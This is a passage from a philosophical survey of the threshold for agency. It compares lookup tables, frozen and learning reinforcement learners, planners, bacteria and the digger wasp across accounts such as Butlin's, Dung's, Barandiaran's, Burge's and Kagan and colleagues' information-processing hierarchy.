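Kenton and colleagues say that a frozen policy is generally not an agent, since it can no longer adapt. Butlin disagrees. He holds that agents are things that perform actions, and that an output is an action if the right kind of process led to it. A frozen system that learned to move to the right still does so because that movement once helped it earn rewards. A learner therefore becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and it remains one when the learning ends. If the capacity to learn were enough, an untrained system that moved at random would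 already be an agent.

| System | Dretske | Kenton and colleagues | Butlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-row table written by a designer | No | No | No |
| Complete table that responds to crossed wires | No | Apparently yes, until it runs out of rows | No |
| Q-learner on the two-square task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same learner, frozen as four rows | Yes | No, but its training process is | Yes |

So on Dretske's and Butlin's accounts, a lookup table can be an agent if it got its entries in the right way. Copying the frozen table into a second robot then raises the same problem as copying the table of the robot that worked out its choices on Monday, because the first robot's learning explains the second robot's movements as well as it explains the first's. Butlin discusses a related case, in which engineers use supervised learning to train a system to imitate a reinforcement learner. He denies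 that the imitator is an agent, because its training was not sensitive to the effects of its outputs. He also says his claims are about particular implementations, not algorithms, which suggests that a direct copy wouldn't be an agent either. But engineers commonly train a system once and install copies of it on many machines, and it would be strange if only the original were an agent.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the field for treating learning as finding the solution to a task instead of as adaptation. Someone who agrees has a reason to side with Kenton and colleagues, because a frozen policy is a solution that has stopped adapting. But if agency required continued adaptation, it would be easy to lose. A person who has driven the same way to work for years, and who would miss a new road sign, is presumably still an agent while driving.

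### Habits and goals

Psychologists distinguish habitual from goal-directed control of behaviour, and this distinction separates the Q-learner from more sophisticated learners. Dung writes in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that a system under goal-directed control represents how valuable different outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to them, then combines the two to calculate the expected value of each action. Under habitual control, a system learns the values of the actions themselves, without representing the outcomes that make them valuable.

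A robot can choose Right, which leads to a battery charger worth 0.7, or Left, which leads to a fresh dust bag worth 0.2. While the robot is parked, an engineer fits a power cable and tells it that charging is now worth nothing. A goal-directed robot looks up where Right leads, finds that the charger is worth zero, and goes left on its first trial. The Q-learner has stored only the value 0.7 for Right, not where that value came from. With a learning rate of 0.5, it visits the useless charger twice before it switches to Left, while a robot with a stored policy keeps visiting the charger.

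Researchers use the same idea to study animals in outcome devaluation experiments. After training, they make a reward less valuable to an animal and test whether it still does what used to earn the reward. Dung cites a 1981 example by Adams and Dickinson and suggests testing artificial systems for goal-directed control by either observing their behaviour or examining their algorithms. Examining the algorithm is safer for a complete table, which could pass a behavioural test by having a row for the news about the charger and going left at once. This possibility hardly matters for animals, because no brain could hold a complete table for everything that might happen to the animal.

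Some writers put the threshold for agency at about this level. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) argues that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model the outcomes of its actions counterfactually. The Q-learner would fail this condition because it stores only one number for each action. But much of what people do is habit, and the standard theory of action doesn't exclude habitual behavior.

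Dung describes agency along five dimensions instead of choosing a single threshold. The last column applies them to a complete lookup table that a designer has filled in for a mobile, talking robot.

| Dimension | Minimal level | High level | Complete table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | It seeks and maintains certain states in varied situations, so that attributing goals helps us predict it | Goal-directed control | Minimal |
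| Autonomy | It starts its own behaviour without someone activating it each time | It also relies more on learning than on knowledge it began with | Minimal |
| Efficacy | It affects its surroundings without a human carrying out its decisions | It achieves its goals in the physical world without help or supervision | High |
| Planning | It has a learned sensitivity to instrumental value | It makes coherent plans over long periods | None |
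| Intentionality | It acts for reasons of its own | (No separate level) | Probably none |

Dung proposes conditions for intentionality that are enough for acting for reasons but may not be necessary. To meet them, a system must have beliefs with some internal structure, be able to combine those beliefs with one another and with different motives, and revise them in the light of new evidence. It must also be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. McDermott would say that a table made from a person's mind can do all this, but a system whose entries never change has no obvious way to revise a belief.

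Dung holds that only minimal goal-directedness is necessary for being an agent at all, and understands it much as Dennett does. So this account counts the complete table as an agent, with a high score for efficacy and low scores elsewhere. That seems more informative than a plain yes or no, but it doesn't settle the dispute about frozen systems. Dung follows Butlin in requiring that a planner's sensitivity to instrumental value be learned rather than built in, on the grounds that agency requires some flexibility. A frozen system meets this requirement because it learned its sensitivity, but it no longer has the flexibility that the requirement is based on.

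### Are simple learners agents too easily?

A Q-learner with 12 numbers can meet Butlin's conditions, though many people will hesitate to put it in the same category as themselves. Butlin means to include such simple systems. His subject is *minimal* agency, which he thinks doesn't require planning with other people, emotion or reflection on one's motives. On this view, the vacuum cleaner is an agent in the way that a very simple animal might be.

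Lockery and Stich similarly think that Dretske's theory fits what biologists know about conditioning and could help explain animal behaviour, but that it is a poor model of human belief. If they are right, a robot that meets Dretske's conditions may not act on beliefs and desires in the sense that the standard theory of action requires.

### Innate behaviour and built-in knowledge

A requirement to learn also excludes systems that seem to be agents. Räz accepts that nobody is an agent at birth. According to Butlin, Dennett asked Dretske why learning must connect a state to a movement when evolution or a designer could do it just as well. One answer is that, without the requirement, thermostats and plants would count as agents. The scarlet gilia's flowers, for example, change colour at the height of summer, so something inside the plant must track the season and cause the change. Butlin finds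 this answer unsatisfying by itself. He adds that agents need some independence from the information that shaped them at the start, and admits that a full defence would need more. He also allows that the right kind of selection could in principle give a system goals, although his two conditions mention only learning.

A robot that plans with knowledge it was given is a harder case. Suppose a designer installs an accurate map of a house and a program for finding routes. Someone blocks a corridor and asks the robot to fetch a cup from the kitchen. The robot compares where several routes would take it and chooses the shortest one still open. Butlin says that such planners are not generally agents, because they haven't learned anything and have little autonomy. Yet this robot chooses by the effects of its actions more directly than the Q-learner does, and it can pursue goals that nobody had in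 mind when building it. Requiring it to have discovered the map seems to confuse how a system gets its information with how it uses it.

### Does the past matter to what a system is now?

Ludwig asks us to imagine discovering that someone had existed for only five minutes. We would still explain her actions by her reasons. If she opened the window, we would say that she wanted fresh air, and her distant past would not seem relevant. On Dretske's view she would have no reasons, because she has no history of learning. Butlin accepts a similar conclusion about Swampman, who he thinks would not immediately be an agent.

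Ludwig also argues that, on Dretske's account, the state in the rat's brain comes to represent the light only when training has made it cause the pressing. The fact that it represents the light therefore can't explain why it causes the pressing. The explanation is that the state was correlated with the light earlier, before it represented anything. This is a serious problem for Dretske, who wanted the content of a belief to explain behaviour, but a less serious one for someone who only wants to say that past learning makes a movement an action.

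Butlin's main argument for looking at a system's history is that some systems are hard to tell apart without it. AlexNet and a trained game-playing network both turn an input into an output without much reasoning at the time. He thinks they differ in why they produce those outputs, and that we can see this only from how they learned. A critic could answer that when neither system is reasoning or learning any more, the difference lies in their training and not in the systems themselves.

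That critic would probably prefer a test like Kenton and colleagues', which depends on how a system would respond to a change from now on. The woman who has existed for five minutes would pass it, because she would stop opening windows if she found that opening them made the room stuffier. But a complete table would also pass if it had enough rows for what happens when windows stop working as expected. To exclude that table without excluding her, the critic needs a condition on what happens inside them now.

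## Thresholds based on self-maintenance, self-movement and flexible control

Several philosophers and biologists think that agency depends on how a thing is organised now, and in particular on differences like the one between a living body and a lookup table. A woman who has existed for only five minutes is already breathing, replacing worn-out cells and keeping her temperature steady, and she would soon die if these processes stopped, whereas a lookup table can be stored for a century without harm. These thinkers disagree about how much organisation is enough, and so about whether a thermostat, a bacterium, a digger wasp or a robot with a complete table is an agent.

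### Sorting information and acting on it

*A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) sets one of the lowest thresholds. It defines an agent as a system that takes in information about its surroundings, gives that information some structure, and uses the result in later interactions. The paper calls this structuring "modelling", but sorting inputs into groups is enough, which is far less than a world model requires.

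Barzegar and colleagues set a low threshold for agency because some interpretations of quantum mechanics describe a system only relative to an observer, and they want to define an observer without referring to minds. Carlo Rovelli counts any physical system that interacts with another as an observer. Barzegar and colleagues think "agent" would then mean only "thing that interacts", so they also require some internal structure. Even a single electron could still qualify, they say, if it sorted its interactions by its position and spin. They admit that this is counterintuitive and reply that agency comes in levels. Systems at higher levels compare new inputs with stored patterns, and those at still higher levels simulate situations they have never met.

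A thermostat meets this threshold because it sorts temperatures into two groups and switches the heater accordingly. The complete table does better than the electron because it responds to everything it has sensed so far. But if electrons can be agents, we learn very little about the table by calling it an agent.

### Keeping oneself going

Barzegar and colleagues describe their definition as very close to the one in *Defining Agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. However, no electron would meet the older definition, which has three conditions.

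Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, a condition they call individuality. An observer decides that a desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace", or where a robot ends. If every boundary needed an observer to draw it, each observer's own boundary would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell avoids this regress by building the membrane that encloses it.

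The system must also be the active source of what it does. Spending energy is a poor test of this, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistics don't help much either, since someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move almost identically on the way down. The diver differs because she changed the conditions of her own interaction with the world. Barandiaran and colleagues write this as

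dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for S and E are symmetrical. The asymmetry comes from the last line, in which the agent's state changes one of the conditions, p, during a period T. For example, when the diver jumps, she changes her conditions from standing on solid ground to free fall.

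Finally, the interaction must go well or badly by the system's own norms. A bacterium that keeps failing to find food will eventually fall apart, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity.

| Case | Marks itself off | Source of the interaction | Own norms | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
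| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A thermostat fails because its makers decided what belongs to it and its owner chose the temperature. The vacuum cleaner with a complete lookup table fails for the same reasons.

The exact definition replaces these conditions with a type of organisation. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, and each would run down outside the network. The network must also adjust how it interacts with its environment in ways that help keep some of these processes going. A candle flame melts the wax and draws in the air that feed it, but it fails this last requirement because it does nothing to avoid a draught.

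Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions in this definition don't require being alive, and argues that this approach can show agency in systems made of people and machines. Barandiaran and colleagues regard life as sufficient for agency but not necessary.

The digger wasp poses a problem for Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. She paralyses a cricket, drags it into a burrow, lays her eggs beside it and leaves for good. This feeds her young but does not help to sustain her. Since the definition applies to one kind of interaction at a time, she would be an agent when she feeds herself but apparently not when she hunts for her offspring. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that habits and patterns of brain activity can also sustain themselves, and that hunting maintains some of those. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency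 through several levels of this sort, from protocells to human autonomy. The reply also helps explain how people who die for a cause can be agents. But if every self-sustaining habit has its own norms, the threshold for agency is much lower than the example of the cell suggests.

### A complete table in a living body

Suppose someone builds a robot that works like a cell. It makes its parts out of what it eats, and it decays within hours if it stops doing so. A complete table determines all its movements, and the table consists of molecules that the body produces and repairs. (Like Block's machine, this robot would need far more room than our universe has.) The body depends on the table to find food, so either would run down without the other. The robot's movements help to maintain them both, so it seems to satisfy the definition. The table would eventually run out of rows, but a designer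 could include enough to outlast the body.

Barandiaran and colleagues might still exclude it, because they say in a footnote that the adjusting can't come from one sub-system in charge, "a kind of central controller". A sub-system that follows a fixed norm, whatever state the rest of the system is in, acts on the system like an outside constraint. A complete table is clearly a central controller, but its choices can depend on the state of the body. Hunger could be one of its inputs, with different rows for "hungry, food on the left" and "full, food on the left", even though the entry in each row is fixed.

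If fixed entries disqualify the robot, some of what bacteria do may not count as agency either. *E. coli* swims towards certain chemicals that it cannot digest, because its receptors respond to the chemical regardless of whether it is useful. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using as their example a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism.

Self-maintenance doesn't capture what Block thought was wrong with lookup tables. If the living robot is an agent, stored answers don't prevent agency, and the vacuum cleaner is disqualified only by its body. If the living robot isn't an agent, the reason is how its body is controlled. The definition also excludes a robot that weighs its goals but has a steel body that needs no upkeep.

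*Defining Agency* also points out that a controller that responds only to its present input may not need a memory if it has a body that can move. Without moving, it can't tell which of two signals came first. With a mobile body, it could roll left after one signal and right after the other, so that its position when the next signal arrives depends on what it has already received. Some of a small table's competence can therefore come from the robot's movements.

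### Frankfurt's spider and Burge's paramecium

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that action doesn't require anything as sophisticated as human intention. A spider walking along the ground controls its own legs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action describes this as a low-level kind of active doing, because the movements have a purpose for the spider. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the spider isn't doing anything. Frankfurt thinks the same contrast exists between raising your arm and having somebody lift it.

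The lecture notes *Mind and Reality* ask whether we can be sure that spiders have no intentions. The question is fair, since some jumping spiders take long detours to reach their prey and lose sight of it on the way. But Frankfurt could make his point with a simpler animal.

For Frankfurt, an agent acts when it *guides* its movements, which doesn't always require interfering with them. A driver coasting downhill who is happy with the car's speed and direction may never touch the brake, but he is still guiding the car because he would step in if it swerved. A complete lookup table would also correct the robot's movements, since it has a row for every way the robot might be knocked off course. Frankfurt needs a way to tell guidance by an agent from guidance by a mechanism inside it. Your pupils usefully widen in dim light, for example, but you don't guide that movement. He gives no general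 rule for drawing this line in a spider, let alone a robot.

Tyler Burge proposes a threshold for agency in *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009). For Burge, a primitive action is behaviour of the whole organism that serves a biological function and comes from the central capacities that coordinate the organism's parts. It needs no beliefs, desires or other representations. A paramecium, a single-celled creature that lives in ponds, acts when it swims or eats. A person who shivers usually isn't acting, because a peripheral system produces the shivering. Burge sets the threshold here because swimming and eating seem to be things a creature does, whether or not it can think. The digger wasp counts as an agent even if her behaviour is quite rigid, since Burge allows that the simplest agency may be no more than reaction. A bacterium probably counts too, but a thermostat doesn't, because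 it isn't an organism.

The word "central" is the weak point in Burge's account. In animals with brains, he can point to the central nervous system, but a paramecium has none. Its nucleus helps regulate nearly everything the cell does, including things Burge wouldn't call actions. He relies on examples instead of a definition, which makes it hard to say what evidence would show he was wrong about the paramecium.

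The living robot would probably meet Burge's condition because its table is a central controller. One lookup coordinates the whole body, and the resulting movements help the robot survive. Barandiaran and colleagues, however, count this central control against the robot being an agent.

Fulda also places bacteria between machines and thinkers, arguing that they are too adaptive to be mere automata but lack a thinker's open-ended responsiveness to reasons. On this view, agency is a capacity to respond to "affordances", the opportunities and dangers that a situation offers. A complete lookup table also has a suitable response to each affordance.

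### The wasp that repeats herself

Philosophers have often used the digger wasp *Sphex* to show that behaviour can look clever but be mindless. In Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version, the wasp leaves her cricket at the mouth of the burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects again, and on one occasion this happened forty times. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, and Dennett referred to the wasp for thirty years. Garrabrant relies on the same view of the wasp when using her as an example of a fixed routine.

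In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported it in 1879. Fabre did fool one wasp forty times, and other wasps in her colony were just as persistent. But when he tried another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket by its antennae after two or three repetitions and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours eventually did the same. The next day, a wasp at a third site fell for the trick every time.

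Wooldridge's likely source is a 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. Its paragraph on the forty repetitions also reports that an American *Sphex* studied by the Peckhams gave up the inspection after a number of trials, but Wooldridge left this out. Keijzer finds that later studies, the last of them from 1985, also had mixed results, and that a wasp sometimes has practical reasons to look again.

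The wasps that changed their routine were responding to what had happened before, which a table with one row for each present stimulus cannot do. A complete table could do it with one row that gives the response "inspect" after the cricket has been moved twice and another that gives "drag it in" after the third time. Fabre's results therefore make the wasp look less like a thermostat, but they don't distinguish her from a complete table. Rigid repetition wouldn't prove that she isn't acting either, since someone who goes back four times to check that she has locked the door is acting each time.

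### When flexibility pays

Peter Godfrey-Smith argues in his 1996 book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with a complex environment, by which he means a varied one. Extended from cognition to agency, his claim suggests that an agent is something that varies its behaviour to suit varied conditions.

Flexibility isn't always an advantage, however. Suppose an animal has two possible responses, each right in one of two conditions. The more common condition holds with probability p, and a cue indicates the true condition with probability r. The animal is right with probability p if it always gives the response suited to the more common condition, and with probability r if it follows the cue. When both mistakes are equally harmful, following the cue is better only if r is greater than p. With p at 0.95 and r at 0.9, the animal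 does better to ignore the cue. A rigid response can therefore be the best one available, so we can't infer an organism's capacities from a single routine.

Kim Sterelny describes a series of stages in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). A "detection system" produces one behaviour in response to one cue. For example, ants remove anything from the nest that smells of an acid given off by dead ants, including live ants that an experimenter has dabbed with it. "Robust tracking" uses several cues for the same thing, which helps because camouflage and mimicry often make some cues unreliable. After that, responses become less tied to particular cues, until a creature can use what it has found out about the world in any of its actions. Human intentional agency is at this end of the series.

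A thermostat is at most a detection system. Sterelny puts swimming bacteria at that stage too, along with birds that remember where they hid food, so the category seems very wide. Even simple organisms may be more than detection systems. The water flea *Daphnia* sinks by day and rises at night, and its depth depends on light, food, temperature and the smell of fish. It appears to compromise between several needs. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* treats such compromises as the core of agency. In the paper's sense, an organism deliberates when it weighs several goals and settles on a combination of them, as bacteria do when they follow chemicals.

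It is also hard to say where wanting begins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sterelny argues that drives can sometimes explain an animal's behaviour as well as desires can, without assuming that the animal represents a goal.

A complete table could match the behavior of the most flexible creature in the series. But the last stage requires a state that carries information about the world and can be used in many different actions, and Chalmers objected that ordinary tables have no such separate states.

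### A measurable hierarchy

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look for a necessary condition that an experimenter could measure. They propose that a system can have agency only if its own activity changes the way it responds, but they don't define agency. In their notation, I is the input, R is the output, ε is random noise and α is a scaling factor that doesn't depend on the input.

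| Class | Rule | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t) | No memory | Simple reflexes, decision trees, on/off thermostats |
| II | R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t) | Memory, but a fixed rule T | Memristors, some electronic filters |
| III | R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t and T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t) | The rule itself changes after each output | Biological neural networks, recurrent artificial ones |

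Only Class III systems can be agents. This requirement is weaker than learning, because the rule doesn't have to change to obtain a reward.

Kagan and colleagues simulated one device from each class. The Class I device was a thermostatic switch. For Class II they used a memristor, a circuit component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already received. For Class III they added a mechanism that adjusts the memristor's sensitivity and baseline based on slowly changing averages of its past activity.

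They fed each device an oscillating signal and plotted output against input. The switch produced two fixed lines. The memristor produced a loop that it retraced on every cycle, which is a standard sign of memory, and the adaptive memristor produced a loop that drifted. They then sped the signal up from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second and fitted a straight line to each four-second stretch:

output ≈ m × input + b

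The slope m settled to a constant for the plain memristor but rose sharply for the adaptive one after about 30 seconds. They also used a square wave to measure how long each output lagged behind its input. The lag was zero for the switch and constant for the plain memristor, but it grew steadily for the adaptive memristor.

These tests show that the measures can distinguish devices built to differ in this way. The thermostat is an odd test case, though, because its switch flips on a timer, whatever the input, so it doesn't regulate anything. Kagan and colleagues also put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean on/off control. They tested no organisms, but a bacterium would probably belong in Class III because its receptors adjust their sensitivity as it swims, and the wasp probably would too because she has a nervous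 system.

A complete table's construction puts it in Class II, since it has a memory and its entries never change. The measures would not reveal this because they use only inputs and outputs, and a complete table of the adaptive memristor's responses would produce the same drifting loop as the memristor itself. Kagan and colleagues themselves warn against inferring agency from outward behaviour.

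The line between Classes II and III is also less firm than it looks. Suppose we count the current rule T_t as part of the system's memory. We can then write

R_t = F(T_t, I_t) + ε_t and T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

where F and G never change. Described like this, every Class III system has a memory and a fixed rule, as a Class II system does. The adaptive memristor's sensitivity is a number that changes according to a fixed equation, and so is the plain memristor's resistance. Kagan and colleagues object to the claim by Abel and colleagues that agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, but their own classes seem to depend on which quantities we call memory and which we call the rule.

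The proposal by Kagan and colleagues and the physics account by Barzegar and colleagues both apply regardless of what a system is made of, but the two set different requirements. A thermostat and a complete table both sort their inputs and act on the result, which is all that the physics account requires. Neither changes how it sorts inputs, so both fail the necessary condition that Kagan and colleagues propose.

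### The power to settle what happens

Helen Steward asks for more than adaptation. Until you raise your hand, it is an open question whether it will go up, and by raising it you settle the question. Steward thinks that every agent has this power, and that nothing could have it in a deterministic world, where the distant past would already have settled everything. In her 2009 paper *Animal Agency*, which Barzegar and colleagues summarise, an agent must:

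- be able to move the whole or parts of something we would call its body;
- have some form of subjectivity;
- have at least rudimentary intentional states;
- control some of its body's movements.

Steward wants her threshold for agency to include many animals but not everything that moves. A thermostat clearly doesn't meet it. A bacterium moves its body but presumably has no point of view. The wasp may meet the threshold, and Fabre's results make it a better candidate than the legend does. In the complete table, the history and the row determine each movement, which leaves nothing for the robot to settle. Block's string-searcher picks at random among the sensible replies, so its reply isn't settled in advance, but random selection doesn't give it control over what happens.

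On this view, if physicists showed that the world was deterministic, we would have to conclude that no animal had ever done anything. A critic can offer a weaker reading, on which you settle whether your hand goes up if it goes up because you decided to raise it, even if earlier events caused your decision. Animals could then act in a deterministic world, but determinism alone couldn't exclude the table, and the critic would have to appeal to its lack of subjectivity or of intentional states.

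### Plans and second-order desires

The highest thresholds concern a kind of agency that may belong only to people. Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in caring about which desires move them to act. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want not to have that desire. If she instead wants the desire to move her, she "identifies" with it. Michael Bratman instead emphasizes plans and "self-governing policies", such as never treating anger as a reason to act. These policies connect a person's earlier and later actions and specify which of her desires count as reasons.

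The thermostat, the bacterium and the wasp have nothing of this sort. Small children may not either, yet they plainly act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele defends the standard theory by arguing that such accounts describe more refined kinds of agency, not what it takes to act at all. Gary Watson raised a different objection to Frankfurt, that a second-order desire is only another desire, so it isn't clear why it should count as what the person really wants any more than the craving does.

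A complete table made from a person's mind would contain rows whose outputs state a policy and follow it until the table ends. Whether the table *has* the policy is the same question as whether it has beliefs. But Bratman's account makes stored answers look less suspicious than Block's does. A plan settles a question early so that a person with limited time doesn't have to reopen it at every step. Someone who decided on Monday to take Friday's train acts on a stored answer when she goes to the station, like the sailor with her plan for each alarm. She can still reconsider if the trains are on strike, and she has to fit the trip in with her other plans for the day.

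## Whether there is a sharp line between a table and an agent

The thresholds described so far range from sorting interactions, as an electron does, to wanting to have different desires, as a person can. It is easier to see where the accounts disagree by rebuilding one robot a little at a time, because examples such as wasps and vacuum cleaners differ in their bodies, histories and control systems all at once.

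### One robot rebuilt in stages

The robot vacuum cleaner with the 1,364-row table can serve as an example. Every version below behaves the same way on the original five-step task. The versions differ in what they store, and some would act differently if the task continued or the room changed.

The *full table* has 1,364 rows, one for each history. Each of the four percepts comes last in 341 histories. The 341 histories that end in the same percept all have the same action, so an engineer can merge their rows. If she merges two rows at a time, she has a *merged table* with 4 rows after 1,360 mergers.

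She then adds a small memory that counts clean readings in a row, up to five. This *counting table* has 24 rows, one for each combination of percept and count, and each row gives an action and a new count. The robot rests against the wall on the sixth clean reading in a row, which can't happen within the first five steps.

The *fixed scorer* stores scores instead of actions. It has 12, one for each of the three actions under each percept, and it takes the action with the highest score for the current percept. The *learner* starts with the same scores but adjusts them by Q-learning, slowly enough that five steps can't change which score is highest.

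The *planner* stores the predicted result of each action in each state. The robot is in A or B, and each square is clean or dirty, so there are 8 possible states. With 3 actions, that makes 24 predictions. The planner also stores the value of a clean A and a clean B, 1 point each per step. It assumes the square it can't see is dirty, tries all nine sequences of two actions in its model, and takes the first action of the best one. On a clean square A, moving right and then sucking earns 1 + 2 = 3 points, and every other sequence earns 2.

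| Version | What it stores | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 1,364 actions | 2,162 bits |
| Merged table | 4 actions | 7 bits |
| Counting table | 24 actions and 24 new counts | 101 bits, plus 3 for the current count |
| Fixed scorer | 12 scores | 96 bits |
| Learner | 12 scores that change | 96 bits |
| Planner | 24 predictions and 2 values | 88 bits |

These sizes assume 8 bits for each score or value and exclude the program that uses them. The order by size doesn't match anyone's ranking by agency. The merged table is by far the smallest, and the planner is about twelve times as large.

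Few of the people below discuss a robot like this one, so several verdicts are extrapolations from what they say about other cases.

| Account | First version that is an agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Full table | It senses and acts |
| McDermott | Full table, if the planner is an agent | A compiler could turn the planner into the full table |
| Dennett | Probably the learner | Its goal helps us predict what it will do when the room changes |
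| Kenton and colleagues | Learner | It would choose differently if its actions had different effects |
| Dretske, Butlin | Learner, or an earlier version that practice produced | Learning must explain what it does |
| Kagan and colleagues | Learner at the earliest | Its own activity changes how it responds |
| Block, extended to agency | Learner or planner, if any | It needs a richness that may involve learning or problem solving |
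| Altair, Wentworth | Planner | It has a model and searches for a plan |
| Standard theory, for realists about belief | Planner at the earliest | It stores what it expects separately from what it values |
| Barandiaran and colleagues, Burge, Steward | None | It doesn't maintain itself, isn't an organism and has no point of view |

The learner and the planner each have something the other lacks, so the versions don't form a steady progression, despite their order. If someone crosses the planner's wires, its predictions stay the same and it keeps driving into the wall. Butlin would not count it as an agent, because it has learned nothing. The learner would eventually adapt to the crossed wires, but it has no model to predict where an action would take it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* requires both adaptation and a model of outcomes, so neither robot qualifies by that standard. A robot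 that corrected its predictions when they failed would have both.

### Programs that calculate some of the answer and look up the rest

Even the merged table makes it hard to say what counts as a lookup table. For Harwood, a table has a row for each input that we can point to. The merged table meets this condition if the inputs are single percepts, but not if they are whole histories. In that case, 341 histories share each row, and the robot has to pick out the latest percept before it looks anything up.

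In the comments on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a reader objected that there is a spectrum between calculating and looking up. A program might calculate the remainder of a number divided by N, then look up the rest of the answer. Another might be able to find an answer only by trying every possibility and checking each one. Harwood, whose own program for squaring last digits mixes the two methods, replied that the reader had used the distinction between them to describe a hybrid, and that such a program is to some degree "actually computing the function".

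People also combine lookup with calculation when they do arithmetic. A pupil who multiplies 47 by 36 on paper is still multiplying, even though she recalls the four single-digit products and works out the rest. She needs to memorise 100 products, whereas a table for every pair of two-digit numbers would need 8,100.

Another commenter thought the distinction rarely matters, because almost all real programs mix the two methods and predicting a program requires knowing which algorithm it uses, not just whether it uses a table. Harwood largely agreed. He cares about the distinction because two programs that match on every input tested so far may differ on a new one. For the same reason, he sees little difference between a calculation and a table that covers every possible input. His distinction therefore helps detect memorised responders, but it gives him no reason to exclude a complete table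 that never has to run past its time limit.

Storing the judge's name in a memory location, or register, is one of the tricks that McDermott ruled out, and it would barely shrink the conversation table. Even if it reduced the tree by a factor of 10,000, which is a generous assumption, McDermott's estimate of 10^17,500 nodes would fall only to 10^17,496. If every register saved as much, a programmer would need about 4,370 of them to get down to 10^20 nodes. Together, the registers would have to track thousands of things the judge might have said, and many replies would depend on several of them at once.

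By that stage the tricks would amount to something like a knowledge base and a program that reasons with it. It would be hard to say which of the 4,370 registers made the system more than a table.

### A sharp line or a vague one

Franklin and Graesser (1996) tried to draw a sharp line in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, with a formal definition meant to separate software agents from programs in general. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* sets a sharp minimum of five elements, and a system that has all five can be more or less of an agent. But each element need only be present "at least in part", so someone still has to decide how small a part is enough.

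Learning seems to offer a cleaner line. If the learning rate α is exactly zero, the learner is the fixed scorer, and at any higher rate it learns. Recall the robot that valued Right at 0.7 and Left at 0.2 when Right stopped giving rewards. After n failures, the value of Right is 0.7 × (1 − α)ⁿ, so the robot switches to Left when

n > ln(0.7 / 0.2) / −ln(1 − α)

With a learning rate of 0.1, the robot switches after 12 failures, and with a rate of 0.001, after 1,253. With a rate of one in a billion, it needs about 1.25 billion failures, which would take about forty years at one trial per second. The line between learning and not learning is sharp, and this last robot is on the learning side, but its owner would never notice. She cares how quickly the robot responds, which varies gradually with the learning rate.

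A vague boundary can still separate clear cases. Nobody can name the minute when day becomes night, but noon and midnight are different. Similarly, Dennett found no "magic moment" in the series of improved thermostats, but that doesn't rule out a clear difference between the first and the last. McDermott makes a stronger claim about his troupe of actors. He denies that there is any credible boundary, "even a fuzzy one", between a delay that leaves the judge in communication with them and one that doesn't. He needs the stronger claim because someone who thinks the finished table is clearly different from a live actor needs only a fuzzy boundary.

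### Several dimensions

Vagueness can't explain why people disagree about the learner and the planner, since neither is simply further along than the other. Chai and Railton suggest thinking of agency as having several dimensions that can each be more or less developed, instead of looking for a canonical definition. Dung's five dimensions are one example. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses four: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It divides each into grades and combines these into "agentic profiles", which range from narrow assistants to highly autonomous general-purpose systems.

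On this approach, the learner scores higher on one dimension and the planner on another, so we can't say which is more of an agent without choosing a dimension or a way to combine them. The weakness of the approach is that it doesn't settle which dimensions belong to agency. Barandiaran and colleagues would add self-maintenance, on which all six robots score zero, and would not let a high score elsewhere make up for it. A profile also leaves open whether the merged table is an agent at all. Dung answers this by making minimal goal-directedness a requirement, which brings back a threshold on one dimension.

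### Floridi and Sanders on levels of abstraction

Perhaps there is no answer until we say how we are describing the system. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give three criteria for an agent:

- *interactivity*: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- *autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus;
- *adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

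They hold that something meets these criteria only at a given *level of abstraction*. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defines a level as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed range of possible values and a statement of what it represents. Someone tasting a wine might record its colour and acidity, while someone buying it records the maker, region and price. A stone isn't interactive if you watch it for ten seconds from ten metres away, but you would see it erode if you watched for long enough.

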